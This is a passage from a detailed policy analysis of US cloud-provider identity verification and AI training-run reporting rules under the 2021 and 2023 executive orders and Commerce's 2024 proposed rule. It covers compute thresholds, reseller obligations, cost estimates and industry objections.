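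Accidents are a less clear-cut omission. Under the interim test, size alone would trigger a training report, so Commerce would learn about a very large foreign model even if the main danger was that its developer might lose control of it. But Commerce would have trouble using a cyber emergency to demand the results of tests for loss of control, or to restrict a model because it might help someone make a pathogen.

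Section 4.2(c) did not cover American customers. An American developer with a powerful enough model would have to report under 4.2(a), but its cloud provider would not separately confirm what it was doing. A foreign developer could also avoid 4.2(c), at least under the orders' own terms, by setting up a Delaware subsidiary and renting the servers through it, because a company organized under American law is not a foreign person.

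### The interim threshold

Commerce was supposed to decide which technical features gave a model potential for malicious cyber use. Until it did, 4.2(c) applied a test based on computing power. A model counted if its training required more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and took place on a cluster with three features:

- the machines were together in a single data center;
- network links of more than 100 gigabits per second connected them, directly or through other machines;
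- their theoretical maximum capacity for AI training was 10^20 operations per second.

An operation here is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication. At full speed, a cluster that just met the test would reach the model threshold in under two weeks:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

Real training runs are slower because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. At 40% utilization, the cluster would perform 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second and need 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

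An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so the cluster would need about 100,000 of them. The order did not specify a precision, and at 8 bits an H100 is about twice as fast, so 50,000 would be enough. Training a given model would take the same number of operations at either precision.

A customer could avoid the combined test by splitting a run between two data centers with 50,000 chips each. Measured at 16 bits, neither site would reach 10^20 operations per second, so the provider would not have to report the run, however large the model. Transformer described training across several sites as less efficient, but expected most companies to need it for the largest runs. But the order applied the model and cluster thresholds separately to American developers, so splitting a run would not have let them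 avoid reporting.

A customer might also rent 50,000 chips at one site and train for 58 days instead of 29. The run would fall outside the rule if "cluster" means only the machines the customer rents. But if it means all the connected machines in the building, a customer using a small part of a giant data center could meet the capacity condition.

Large data centers have since made that condition easier to satisfy. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. It also estimates that the Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, seven times the order's figure. At 40% utilization, a site of that size could carry out 10^26 operations in about four days.

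### How many training runs would pass

The model threshold was high when Biden signed the order. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, then among the most capable models available, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of the threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025) note in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that the European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations.

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it believed had passed 10^25 operations. Only two, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10^26), had estimates above 10^26. Another eight, all from OpenAI or Google, had no numerical estimate.

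Seven of the 33 models came from Chinese, French or Saudi developers, the kind of customer that section 4.2(c) concerned. The largest of the seven, the Chinese model GLM-4-Plus, was trained with an estimated 3.6 × 10^25 operations, about a third of the threshold. On these figures, American providers would not have had to file a training report on any of the seven, even if their five developers had rented American servers.

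Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 10 notable models would be trained with more than 10^26 operations by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its projections for the start of 2027 ranged from about 10 in the cautious scenario to about 80 in the aggressive one.

Developments in 2026 suggest that the middle figure may be too high. On December 4, Anthropic co-founder Kaplan (2026) published data on how well the company's models had learned to predict text, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. At almost the same time, another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, many of them with far fewer. These included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*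 (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. McCandlish's figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*. Other Claude models may well have used more. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations.

Outsiders cannot say exactly how many models were trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the total is probably between a handful and a few dozen. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, writes that estimates of training compute can be wrong by a factor of 30 and that half of the models, including most of the leading ones, have no estimate. Every model with a public estimate above 10^26 in these figures is American, and section 4.2(c) would not require a provider to report an American company's training run.

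The bigger problem for a rule about hacking is that a threshold of 10^26 operations no longer separates the most capable models from the rest. If Anthropic can advance the frontier with less computation, a foreign developer with similar methods could train a very capable model without triggering a report. The order let Commerce revise the test, but a lower threshold would cover many more customers with no connection to hacking. In May 2025, Epoch AI counted at least 324 models that had probably been trained with more than 10^23 operations.

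Commerce could instead test what models can do. A June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity took that approach, defining "covered frontier models" by their advanced cyber capabilities, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Participation under the order is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns of gaps if major developers decline. A cloud provider would also struggle to apply such a test, because it ordinarily cannot see what hacking capabilities a customer's finished model has.

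## The 2024 proposed rule, step by step

Commerce published its proposed rule on January 29, 2024, one day after the 90-day deadline in President Biden's order, and accepted public comments until April 29. The rule combined Biden's scheme with President Trump's. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, pointed out in *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024) that other industries already have know-your-customer requirements.

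The notice contains a preamble, which explains what Commerce intended, and the proposed regulations (sections 7.300 to 7.310), which would bind companies. The two conflict in several places, and in a final rule the regulations would normally prevail.

The regulations cite IEEPA, the National Emergencies Act, the 2021 order and a 2019 order on technology supply chains as their legal authority. They don't cite Biden's 2023 order, although the training reports and the duties concerning foreign resellers come from it. The omission may be an oversight, but it matters because IEEPA gives its powers to the president, and Commerce can use them only if an order delegates them.

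### Who would have to comply

The rule would apply to any "United States person" that offers infrastructure as a service (IaaS), a term with the same meaning as in the 2021 order. The rule would cover companies that run their own data centers, their foreign branches, and American resellers. A company that only resells could adopt its supplier's identification program instead of writing its own, if the supplier agreed.

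The U.S. Department of Commerce sided with the commenters who wanted foreign subsidiaries left out. An American cloud company's Irish subsidiary would therefore not be a US provider, and the rule would not apply to it if it sold capacity from its own servers in Ireland. But the rule defines a foreign reseller as any foreign person that sets up an account to provide the service to others, with no exception for companies in the same group. The subsidiary might therefore count as a foreign reseller if it sold its parent's capacity, and the parent would then have to make it run the checks.

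The rule would apply to independent foreign resellers indirectly, through their American providers. Commerce would order those providers to deal only with resellers that check their customers, and the providers would presumably write that condition into their contracts.

### Which services count

The proposed rule repeats the 2021 order's definition of an IaaS product. Under that definition, the service must provide processing, storage, networks or other fundamental computing resources, and customers must be able to run software that is not predefined. An online spreadsheet fails the software condition because the customer can only use the program that the company supplies.

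In the preamble, Commerce wrote that the definition would also capture three services that help the internet run:

- content delivery networks, which keep copies of a website's files on servers in many places so that pages load faster;
- proxy services, which relay a customer's traffic so that it appears to come from the proxy;
- domain name resolution, which turns a website's name into the numerical address that computers use.

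Domain name registration, which records who has the right to use a name, would fall outside the definition. Commerce reasoned that a registrar does not provide the customer processing, storage or a network. With the other services, the customer relies on hardware somebody else manages.

That reasoning addresses only one of the two conditions. Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued* points out that customers use proxies and name resolution for predefined tasks and cannot run an operating system on them. Commerce's argument would also cover an online spreadsheet, since its users rely on hardware they do not manage. Content delivery networks are a closer case because some let customers run their own small programs on the network's servers.

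Commerce had a practical reason to include proxies, because attackers use them to hide where their traffic comes from. The GRU's overseas relay computer served much the same purpose in 2016. But to include proxies, Commerce needed a definition that covered them. Even the exclusion for registrars is uncertain. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group, warned that the rule could still cover them as resellers of the registries' services.

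### Telling foreign customers from American ones

According to the preamble, every identification program would have to collect the same minimum information from all prospective customers: name, address, means and source of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to access the account. Providers would then verify the identities of only the foreign customers.

The regulations are narrower and would require the full list only from foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, the people who own or control a corporate customer. For everyone else, the provider would decide what information it needed to establish whether the customer was American. Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024) interprets the rule this way. Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* describes the written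 program as a way to verify American customers and take additional steps for foreign ones.

Akin's description may be closer to what would happen in practice. A provider could not accept a US address alone as proof that a customer was a US person, because the regulations require "reasonable due diligence" to establish the true identity of anyone who claims to be one. Once the provider had determined that the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, the rest of the rule would not apply to the account. Commerce had asked in 2021 whether checks on foreigners would require checks on everyone, and the text of its proposed rule suggests that they would, at least in a lighter form.

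Checking wholly American accounts creates a legal difficulty, because IEEPA covers property in which a foreigner has an interest, and no foreigner ordinarily has an interest in such an account. The government would have to defend the check as a necessary step in finding the foreign accounts.

### The people behind a company

The rule defines a beneficial owner as an individual who either exercises "substantial control" over a customer or owns or controls at least 25% of it. If a beneficial owner is foreign, the provider must collect and verify that person's details, even if the customer is an American company.

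Covering accounts with foreign beneficial owners would make it harder to avoid the checks by setting up a Delaware subsidiary, which looked possible under the two orders' own terms. For example, a Delaware company that rents servers is a US person, but if a foreign founder owns all of it, its account would be subject to the rule because the founder is a foreign beneficial owner.

The ownership test is easy to avoid if several people share a company. Five foreign founders with 20% each would all fall below the 25% threshold, and the provider would have to determine which of them, if any, had substantial control. The same problem arises with the American subsidiary of a large listed company if no shareholder of the parent holds close to 25%. The regulations do not define substantial control, and Commerce asked the public what the term should mean.

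### Collecting and verifying the details

Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have to obtain nearly all the details listed in the 2021 order. The rule adds where the customer will use the service and, for a company, the names of its beneficial owners and the country or state under whose laws it exists.

The details due in advance include the dated log of IP addresses, which no provider could have before the customer uses the account. Commerce presumably meant the log to start when the account opens, and a final rule would need to state that.

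The rule leaves out the national identification number, which the 2021 order had told the U.S. Department of Commerce to include. Commerce concluded from public comments that verifying the numbers would be too burdensome and was not necessary to establish identity. A provider that relied on a passport would still have to keep a copy or description of it.

The provider would then verify the information well enough to form a "reasonable belief" about the customer's true identity, the same standard banks follow. It could use documents, other sources or both, and its procedures would have to suit its size, its products and the risks its customers presented. The proposed rule does not name any acceptable document, although the 2021 order had asked for rules setting out the types of documentation required. This flexibility would help a small web host with few foreign customers. It would also let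 two providers apply very different checks to the same person, and an attacker could look for a provider with weaker checks.

Each program would also have to specify when the provider should refuse an account after a failed check, when it should close one, and what the customer may do in the meantime, perhaps with restricted permissions or closer monitoring. Legitimate customers who failed the check, or whose identities had been stolen, would need a way to correct the problem.

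The proposed rule is unclear about whether customers could use a server before passing the identity check. It requires procedures for verifying the customer "prior to opening the Account", but it also provides for customers who use an account while verification continues. Commerce asked for comments on whether to allow this. According to Mayer Brown's *Department of Commerce Seeks Comment on Proposed CIP Requirement* (2024), banks typically restrict accounts until verification is complete. Cloud providers' restrictions would have to be tight to work, because an attacker may need a server for only a few hours.

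After an account opened, customers would have to tell the provider when they added beneficial owners, and the provider would periodically confirm that its information was still accurate.

### Records and reports to Commerce

Providers would have to keep the customer's details, a record of how they verified them, and an explanation of how they resolved any substantive discrepancy. They would keep these records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it, compared with five years for banks. Two years may be too short for a complicated hacking case, since investigators may discover an intrusion long after it began and then need more time to trace the server.

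The provider would keep the ordinary customer files and would have to limit access to employees who needed it and protect the files with encryption or other means. One stated purpose of the rule is to "facilitate law enforcement requests" for the records. An investigator would still have to request a particular customer's file, but the file would be more likely to contain useful information.

Commerce would receive information about the program as a whole. Each provider would submit a certification form describing:

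- how it verified identities and detected malicious activity;
- how it detected training runs that could produce a covered AI model;
- how many customers and relevant employees it had;
- which foreign resellers sold its services;
- how many accounts belonged to foreign customers it had not verified, and when it would shut them down if verification kept failing.

The provider would renew the certification every year, confirm that it had updated the program for new products and threats, and report significant changes between renewals. A new provider would have to certify its program before giving any foreign customer an account. The U.S. Department of Commerce expected to require existing providers to comply within a year of publishing a final rule.

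Commerce could require a provider to submit a copy of any written program within ten calendar days and order it to correct any shortcomings. It could also assess a provider's compliance, recommend changes and request an audit. Commerce would choose which providers to assess at its "sole discretion", based partly on the risk that hackers were using their services. Ignoring a recommendation could bring a provider more scrutiny, because the proposed regulations list that as a risk factor.

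### What providers would owe for their foreign resellers

An American provider would have to ensure that each foreign reseller had a written identification program that met the same standards for collecting, verifying and keeping customers' details. Mayer Brown expected providers to impose their own programs on resellers, much as banks do with their financial technology partners. The provider would gather information from its resellers and submit their certifications to Commerce every year. It would also have to give Commerce a copy of a reseller's program within ten days of a request.

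If evidence showed that a reseller had no working program, or was not trying in good faith to prevent malicious use, the provider would have to take steps to close the reseller's account. The provider would have to end the relationship within 30 calendar days if it knew the reseller had not fixed the problem, or if continuing would increase the risk of malicious use. Almost any reseller adds some risk, so the second ground, read literally, could require a provider to drop a reseller that had followed every rule.

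The American provider would in effect regulate businesses it does not own. It could inspect a reseller's written procedures, but it would have more trouble finding out whether the staff followed them. Oversight would be harder still when resellers sell to other resellers, because the definition of a foreign reseller seems to include companies two or three steps down the chain, with which the provider has no contract.

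### The exemption for abuse-deterrence programs

A provider could ask Commerce to exempt it from the identification program if it had an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program" to detect and stop misuse. The provider would watch for "Red Flags", such as suspicious identity documents, unusual account activity, or a warning from a victim or the police. Depending on the case, it might respond by contacting the customer, suspending the account or notifying law enforcement. The board or a senior manager would have to approve the program, and the provider would have to train its staff, oversee its resellers and keep the program up to date.

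Commerce would also consider whether the provider cooperated voluntarily with investigators and took part in an industry group that shared threat data. It would consult the same defense, justice, homeland security and intelligence officials as under the 2021 order, and it could revoke an exemption at any time. A foreign reseller could also qualify, and its American supplier would then not have to oversee the reseller's identification program.

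Cleary Gottlieb's *Proposed Rulemaking by U.S. Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations* (2024) suggested that the exemption could be more burdensome than the checks it replaced. That is probably true for a small company, but a large provider with a security team may already do much of the work the exemption requires. Watching what accounts do could also catch an attacker who passed the identity check with a forged passport, so the exemption might work better than the main rule against the state-backed hackers who best fit the 2015 emergency.

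The exemption would not cover training reports, which contain much of the same customer information, including payment details and the log of IP addresses. An exempt provider would therefore still need a way to identify any foreign customer that trained a large model.

### How Commerce would impose special measures

The rule includes the 2021 order's two special measures, one against a foreign jurisdiction and one against particular foreign persons. Commerce could open a case on its own initiative or after a referral from another agency or a provider. It would evaluate the evidence against the factors in the order, consult the other departments and decide whether to prohibit accounts or attach conditions to them.

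The secretary would then issue an unclassified written determination explaining the grounds, and notify one committee in each chamber of Congress within ten days. The measure would expire after 365 days unless the secretary published a notice finding that it was still necessary. Section 7.307, which sets out this procedure, does not give the foreign person a chance to respond before the decision. By contrast, the section on penalties would give American companies 30 days to contest a proposed fine.

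The proposed rule is inconsistent about when a measure would take effect. In the preamble, the U.S. Department of Commerce wrote that a determination would take effect 30 days after publication. Under the proposed regulations, the measure would take effect as soon as the secretary issued the determination, but no provider would have to act on it for 180 days. If providers waited the full 180 days, a measure that lasted 365 days would restrict accounts for only 185 of them, and hackers who change servers within days would have plenty of time to leave before the restrictions began.

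The 2021 order had also set a single 180-day delay, starting on the date of the final verification rules. Commerce seems to have turned this into a delay for every measure. Commerce also kept the order's inconsistent wording about countries whose hackers buy directly from American providers. Cleary Gottlieb noted that the proposal did not single out any jurisdiction.

### Penalties

The 2021 order did not mention penalties, so Commerce proposed using the civil and criminal maximums in IEEPA. Violations would include failing to run an identification program, failing to file a certification or training report, continuing to deal with a noncompliant reseller, and giving Commerce false information. Commerce expected unintentional violations to lead more often to civil penalties, and knowing or intentional ones could lead to criminal charges.

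A company facing a civil penalty would receive a written explanation and could petition against the penalty within 30 days. The secretary would then have 30 days to decide. Civil liability under IEEPA does not require willfulness, so a provider could owe a large sum because an employee missed a filing date. Commerce could choose to seek a smaller penalty.

### When a provider would report a training run

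Section 7.308 would require a provider to report a foreign person's transaction if it leads, or might lead, to the training of a covered model. This would include transactions "on behalf of" a foreign person, such as an American subsidiary training a model for its foreign parent. The customer could start training before the provider filed the report.

The proposed rule covers models that meet the 2023 order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model" or otherwise have "technical parameters of concern". The model must also have capabilities that could aid or automate malicious cyber activity. The rule's examples include finding software vulnerabilities, tricking people into revealing passwords, and controlling hacked computers remotely.

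Another example is generating or spreading disinformation, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the rule. The rule's definition of malicious cyber activity requires an attempt to compromise computers, networks or the information on them, and a false news story need not involve one. If Commerce treated a model as covered because it could write propaganda, the rule would move away from the emergency that gives it its legal basis.

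### The technical conditions

Providers could not apply such a definition on its own, so the U.S. Department of Commerce planned to publish technical conditions, and any model that met them would be covered. The proposed regulations contain no numbers, but the department suggested that the conditions might include the amount of computing used in training, as in the 2023 order's interim threshold of 10^26 operations.

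The secretary could update the conditions through "interpretive rules" in the Federal Register. An interpretive rule explains what existing law means, and agencies can normally issue one without inviting public comment. But Commerce described these updates as binding, and they would determine which companies had to report. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected that this would create new legal duties without the required procedure. Quick updates would be useful because a threshold can become outdated within a year or two, but Commerce could get some of that speed with short comment periods.

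The rule's reach would depend largely on the threshold Commerce chose. The rule defines training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", which on its face includes small adjustments to a finished model. It also covers transactions that only *could* result in training. With a low threshold, nearly every foreign customer renting AI chips might be covered.

A high threshold would let providers rule out most customers by arithmetic. Suppose that a foreign company rents 1,000 H100 chips for a year and uses them at 40% of their maximum speed of about 10^15 operations per second:

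1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 operations.

That is about an eighth of the interim threshold, so even without knowing anything about the customer's software, the provider could conclude that this contract alone would not produce a covered model.

### What counts as knowledge

A provider would have to report only when it had "knowledge" of a covered transaction. Commerce took the definition from its export control regulations, and it covers both actual knowledge and awareness of a "high probability" that something exists or will happen. Investigators can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids them. The Bureau of Industry and Security had earlier proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard to the export definition and replacing the words "high probability", but the 2024 notice still uses the older wording.

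Under this definition, a vague suspicion would not be enough. But when Commerce discussed penalties, it referred to a provider that "knows or should know" of a transaction, which sounds stricter on providers. The certification form would also require each company to describe the tools it used to detect relevant training runs, so a provider could not just wait for customers to report them. Mayer Brown concluded that the rule would in practice raise the standard of due diligence.

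Large training runs are hard for providers to detect. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, told Commerce that providers normally see how much computing capacity a customer uses and on what type of infrastructure, but not the model itself. A customer that keeps tens of thousands of AI chips busy for a month is very probably training a large model, but it could also be running an existing one for millions of users, and the provider might have to ask to find out which.

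The rule gives four examples of covered transactions. In the simplest, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a qualifying model on an American provider's machines. In the second, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in computing credits, with reason to believe that the recipient will use them to train a qualifying model. In the third, an American company agrees to train a smaller model for a foreign client and learns partway through that the model will qualify, at which point the transaction becomes reportable. In the last, the machines are in a building that belongs to someone else, and the company doing the training must report, not the owner of the building.

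### Contents and deadlines

The provider would file its report within 15 calendar days of the transaction or of learning about it. The report would identify the customer and its ultimate beneficial owner, with the same kinds of contact, payment and IP address information as the customer file. It would also cover the training run:

- the estimated number of computing operations;
- the expected start and completion dates;
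- training practices, including the type of AI chip;
- the customer's policies for protecting the model's weights;
- any security breach in the previous four years that had given someone unauthorized access to weights or source code.

Only the customer would know some of this information, particularly its history of breaches. The provider would have to obtain the answers by contract and, although it could not easily check them, certify that the report was "true, correct, and complete". It would have 15 days to correct a report after learning of a mistake.

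Commerce could also ask for further information about "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security", again with 15 days to reply. This wording covers much more than hacking. Under it, Commerce could ask whether a model could help design a pathogen, but the 2015 emergency would give little support for that question.

### A foreign company renting through a reseller

Suppose a Brazilian company wants to train a model that meets Commerce's technical conditions. It rents a large cluster from a reseller in Portugal, which gets the capacity from an American provider's data center in Ohio. On March 1, the Brazilian company and the reseller sign a contract that describes the model. None of the three companies has an exemption.

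| When | Who acts | What the rule would require |
|---|---|---|
| Before the provider supplies the reseller | American provider | Collect and verify the reseller's details, including its foreign beneficial owners, and send Commerce a certification of the reseller's identification program |
| Before the developer's account opens | Portuguese reseller | Collect the developer's details and verify the company and its foreign beneficial owners |
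| By March 16 | Portuguese reseller | Send a training report to the American provider |
| By March 31 | American provider | File the reseller's report with Commerce |
| Within 15 days of any follow-up request | American provider | Send Commerce the additional information |

The Brazilian company would have no duty to report to Commerce. It would answer the reseller's questions because it could not otherwise get the servers. Its full customer file would stay in Portugal, but the training report would give Commerce the company's name, payment details and IP addresses.

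The same Portuguese reseller would collect and verify an ordinary customer's details but would not routinely send them to the American provider or to Commerce. If that customer were a hacker renting one small server, an investigator would have to get his details from Portugal. The rule would therefore give the government more immediate information about a company training a model than about someone using a server to break into computers, even though the emergency concerns such break-ins.

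The American provider might also discover the training run on its own, for example by seeing the reseller's whole cluster working at full capacity. If this gave it knowledge on March 5 of a covered transaction, its own report would be due on March 20, before the deadline for passing on the reseller's report. It would probably need the reseller's help to name the customer.

These deadlines would give Commerce little time to react. A cluster that barely met the 2023 order's interim test could finish a qualifying training run in about 29 days. If the developer started on March 2, it would finish around when the report was due. Commerce would learn who had trained the model, but probably too late to intervene.

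The deadlines work even less well if the developer hides its plans. Suppose it claims to be running weather simulations, and the reseller learns the truth on April 5. The reseller would have until April 20 to report to the provider. But the provider's 30 days run from the transaction, so its deadline would have passed on March 31, before anyone but the developer knew about the training. Commerce could fix this by starting each company's reporting period when that company learns of the training.

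If the reseller failed to report, the provider would first notify it and ask for written confirmation that it had complied or corrected the problem. If evidence later showed that the reseller had done neither, the provider would have to suspend the reseller's service until it received adequate assurances. The suspension could cut off all the reseller's other customers, including businesses that had passed every check.

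## Objections to the proposed rule and what became of it

Commerce received 21 comments on its 2021 notice. It received nearly 500 on the proposed rule, according to Friedman in *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers*. Many of the most detailed comments came from cloud companies' trade associations, which had an interest in a weaker rule. Both the associations' cost figures and the government's were rough.

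### What Commerce expected the rule to cost

The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) estimated that American companies would pay between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, with start-up costs spread over ten years. The range is wide mostly because Commerce did not know how many companies the rule would cover. The low estimate includes 25 providers, and the high estimate adds all 1,812 American firms in the census category for telecommunications resellers, although Commerce thought most of them did not resell cloud infrastructure.

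The Internet Infrastructure Coalition replied that Commerce had picked the wrong category. A closer match, covering web hosting and data processing, had more than 17,000 entities in 2021. That number is probably too high, since a data processor need not rent out servers, but it suggests that the true count could exceed 1,837.

| Task | What Commerce assumed | Cost per provider |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule | 12 hours, mostly a lawyer's | $1,806, once |
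| Writing an identification program | 80 hours of a manager's time | $9,440, once |
| Teaching foreign resellers about the rule | 130 hours | $15,730, once |
| Checking new accounts | 100 to 1,000 accounts at $39 each | $3,894 to $38,940 a year |
| Updating the program | One to three updates a year | $4,872 to $39,624 a year |
| Certifying the program to Commerce | 13 to 29 hours | $1,729 to $3,617 a year |
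| Handling reports on resellers and AI training | 28 to 80 hours | $4,084 to $11,000 a year |

For a provider with foreign resellers, these items add up to about $27,000 at the start and then between $14,600 and $93,200 a year.

The low estimate is very hard to believe. It assumes that 20 companies would each check 100 new accounts a year, or 2,000 nationwide, even though the 25 providers presumably include the four large ones that Commerce said dominate the market. The high estimate implies about 1.8 million accounts. Neither estimate includes verifying existing foreign customers, whom the 2021 order also covers.

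Commerce's cost estimates in the table include only staff time, not software, secure storage or the fees of companies that verify identity documents. The estimate of $39 per account is for 20 minutes of an operations manager's time. Commerce also allowed an average of 20 minutes for each training report, although each one would need a lot of detail.

The notice's estimate of the government's own costs contains a mistake. The U.S. Department of Commerce expected two employees to spend ten hours apiece on each of 500 notifications, at $102.30 an hour. That comes to about $1.02 million, but the notice lists $409,200.

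Commerce did not put a dollar value on the benefits. It wrote that the costs of attacks were "undoubtedly high", but did not estimate how many attacks involve rented American servers or how many of those the checks would prevent. It could at least have calculated how much harm the rule would have to prevent to cover its costs, which is about $172 million a year on the high estimate. Stopping one very large attack might prevent that much harm, but the analysis does not show that the rule would stop one.

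Commerce also could not estimate the number of foreign resellers, and it left their compliance costs out of the total because foreign companies would bear them. The total does not include sales lost to foreign competitors.

### The burden on small providers

One member of the Internet Infrastructure Coalition estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up an identification program, while Commerce had estimated $9,440. The higher estimate comes from an unnamed company that would have to pay the cost, but it includes work that Commerce left out, such as rebuilding the sign-up process and connecting it to an identity verification service.

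The coalition's other comparison, a 2022 survey in which banks reported spending $500 to $4,500 on each customer review, is weaker. The survey came from Fenergo, which sells software for such reviews. Large banks also often have to trace the ownership of complicated corporate clients, and checking one person's passport should cost much less. Commerce's $39 figure may be about right for an individual but far too low for a foreign company with several owners.

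Voci (2024), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asked for lighter duties for smaller providers. The Commerce Department had already considered and rejected an exemption for small companies because attackers could then use the exempt ones. This is a good reason, since a hacker needs only one provider that does not check customers' identities, and a small server is often enough.

Commerce pointed small companies to the exemption for providers with abuse-deterrence programs. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and communications companies, doubted that anyone could rely on it. The proposal sets no timetable for deciding applications, and Commerce could revoke an exemption at any time without notice or appeal. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected that an exempt provider would have to look out for suspicious identity documents, which it could do only if it collected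 them.

### Losing foreign customers

Foreign competitors would not have to run the checks, so commenters expected some customers to switch to them. BSA (2024) argued that making customers wait for verification would put American providers at a disadvantage, and asked Commerce to let customers use their accounts while verification was pending. Voci also worried about Chinese cloud companies, which he accused of selling below cost in emerging markets.

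Associations representing German and Japanese companies also opposed the rule. In a joint letter with CCIA (2024) and eight other groups, they warned that it could drive customers away from American services.

How many customers would leave probably depends on what they buy. Plenty of companies around the world rent out small servers, so a customer who objects to identity checks can easily go elsewhere. A customer who needs tens of thousands of advanced AI chips has far fewer choices, because most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States.

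Voci proposed checking only customers from "countries of concern", or at least exempting allies and close trading partners. This would greatly reduce the burden. But an attacker in Russia could claim to be in Canada, so providers would still need to verify where customers are, which would bring back much of the work the exemption was supposed to remove.

Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), suggested persuading allies to adopt similar checks. That would help reduce both lost business and evasion, though it would take much longer than issuing an American rule.

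### Whether the checks would stop capable attackers

Industry commenters relied heavily on a September 2023 report by the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a group of industry executives that advises the president. As the Internet Infrastructure Coalition quotes it, the committee concluded that the checks "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign attackers. It also warned that the market in stolen identities would grow to meet the attackers' demand.

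The committee's members came from industries with a stake in the outcome, and the committee said it had not seen any rigorous study of policies that try to separate foreign abusers from domestic ones. Its conclusion was therefore a judgment by experienced people rather than a finding from data, as was Commerce's belief that the checks would help.

Commenters doubted that the identity checks would stop foreign hackers. CCIA pointed to Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that hides its attacks behind hijacked routers and cameras, which it can use without signing up for an account. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* (2024) predicted that attackers would pose as Americans or pay Americans to open accounts for them, because the rule treats American customers more lightly. It thought the checks would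 be a "mere inconvenience" to sophisticated state hackers.

Feldgoise and Dohmen accepted that the checks would not stop every attacker but called them an important first step. That view is easier to defend when the attackers are ordinary criminals than when they are state-backed hackers.

Some attackers would rent servers abroad instead, which the Internet Infrastructure Coalition presented as a failure of the rule. The government might see this as a partial success, since traffic from an unfamiliar foreign server can look more suspicious to an American company than domestic traffic, and American intelligence agencies face fewer legal limits when they monitor servers overseas.

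The Institute for Security and Technology wanted to reverse the rule's structure, so that abuse-deterrence programs would be the normal requirement and identity checks the fallback. It also liked the idea of a consortium in which providers share information about abuse. The two approaches work well together because a provider that detects an attack can close the account, but investigators will still want to know who paid for the account.

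### Identity documents from Americans

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a digital rights group, argued that to tell foreign customers from American ones, providers would in practice have to demand documents from Americans. Because foreign visitors can get US driver's licenses, it thought only a passport, a green card or possibly a birth certificate would prove that someone was a US person. It expected many providers to keep copies in case of an audit, so it proposed requiring them to destroy the documents promptly after confirming a customer's status.

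The group's account of acceptable proof is too strict because it treats only citizens and permanent residents as US persons. The order's definition also includes anyone located in the United States, so a visitor with a driver's license may well be a US person while in the country. A provider would therefore not necessarily need to see a passport, although a license is imperfect evidence because the visitor could still have it after leaving.

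Commerce could also reply that its proposal requires only "reasonable due diligence" for customers who claim to be American, and allows methods that do not involve documents, such as comparing a customer's address with a credit card record. But the proposal does not specify when such a comparison is enough. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition expected cautious companies to collect too much information, given the size of the penalties. Commerce could largely fix this by publishing a short list of methods that providers may safely use.

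CCIA objected that the cloud rule would lead many companies to build large new collections of sensitive American data at a time when the Justice Department was writing rules to keep such collections away from hostile governments.

### European privacy law and privacy abroad

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. The Center for Democracy & Technology argued that keeping foreign customers' details for two years after an account closes conflicts with those principles. BSA wanted a maximum of 90 days and noted that a Commerce agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, advises organizations to keep personal information only as long as necessary.

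A 90-day limit would satisfy privacy regulators more easily, but providers might delete the records before investigators discovered an intrusion.

The U.S. Department of Commerce had answered the European objection only briefly in its proposal, writing that it had tried to stay within international obligations, "either because the specific information requested is not protected" or because an exemption applied. It did not identify any exemption. The most obvious candidate, the GDPR provision that lets a company process data to comply with a legal obligation, does not work because the obligation must come from European or member-state law. A provider might instead claim a legitimate interest in preventing fraud, but would have to weigh that interest against the customer's rights. That claim is easier to justify for a name and a payment record than for a two-year log of every connection.

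In July 2023 the European Commission had approved the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, the replacement for Privacy Shield. CCIA and its fellow signatories also warned that the cloud rule could increase tensions over that decision if Europeans thought American companies were collecting identities for the police. The training reports would have been harder to defend than the customer files, because providers would have sent them to the US government without any request about a particular person.

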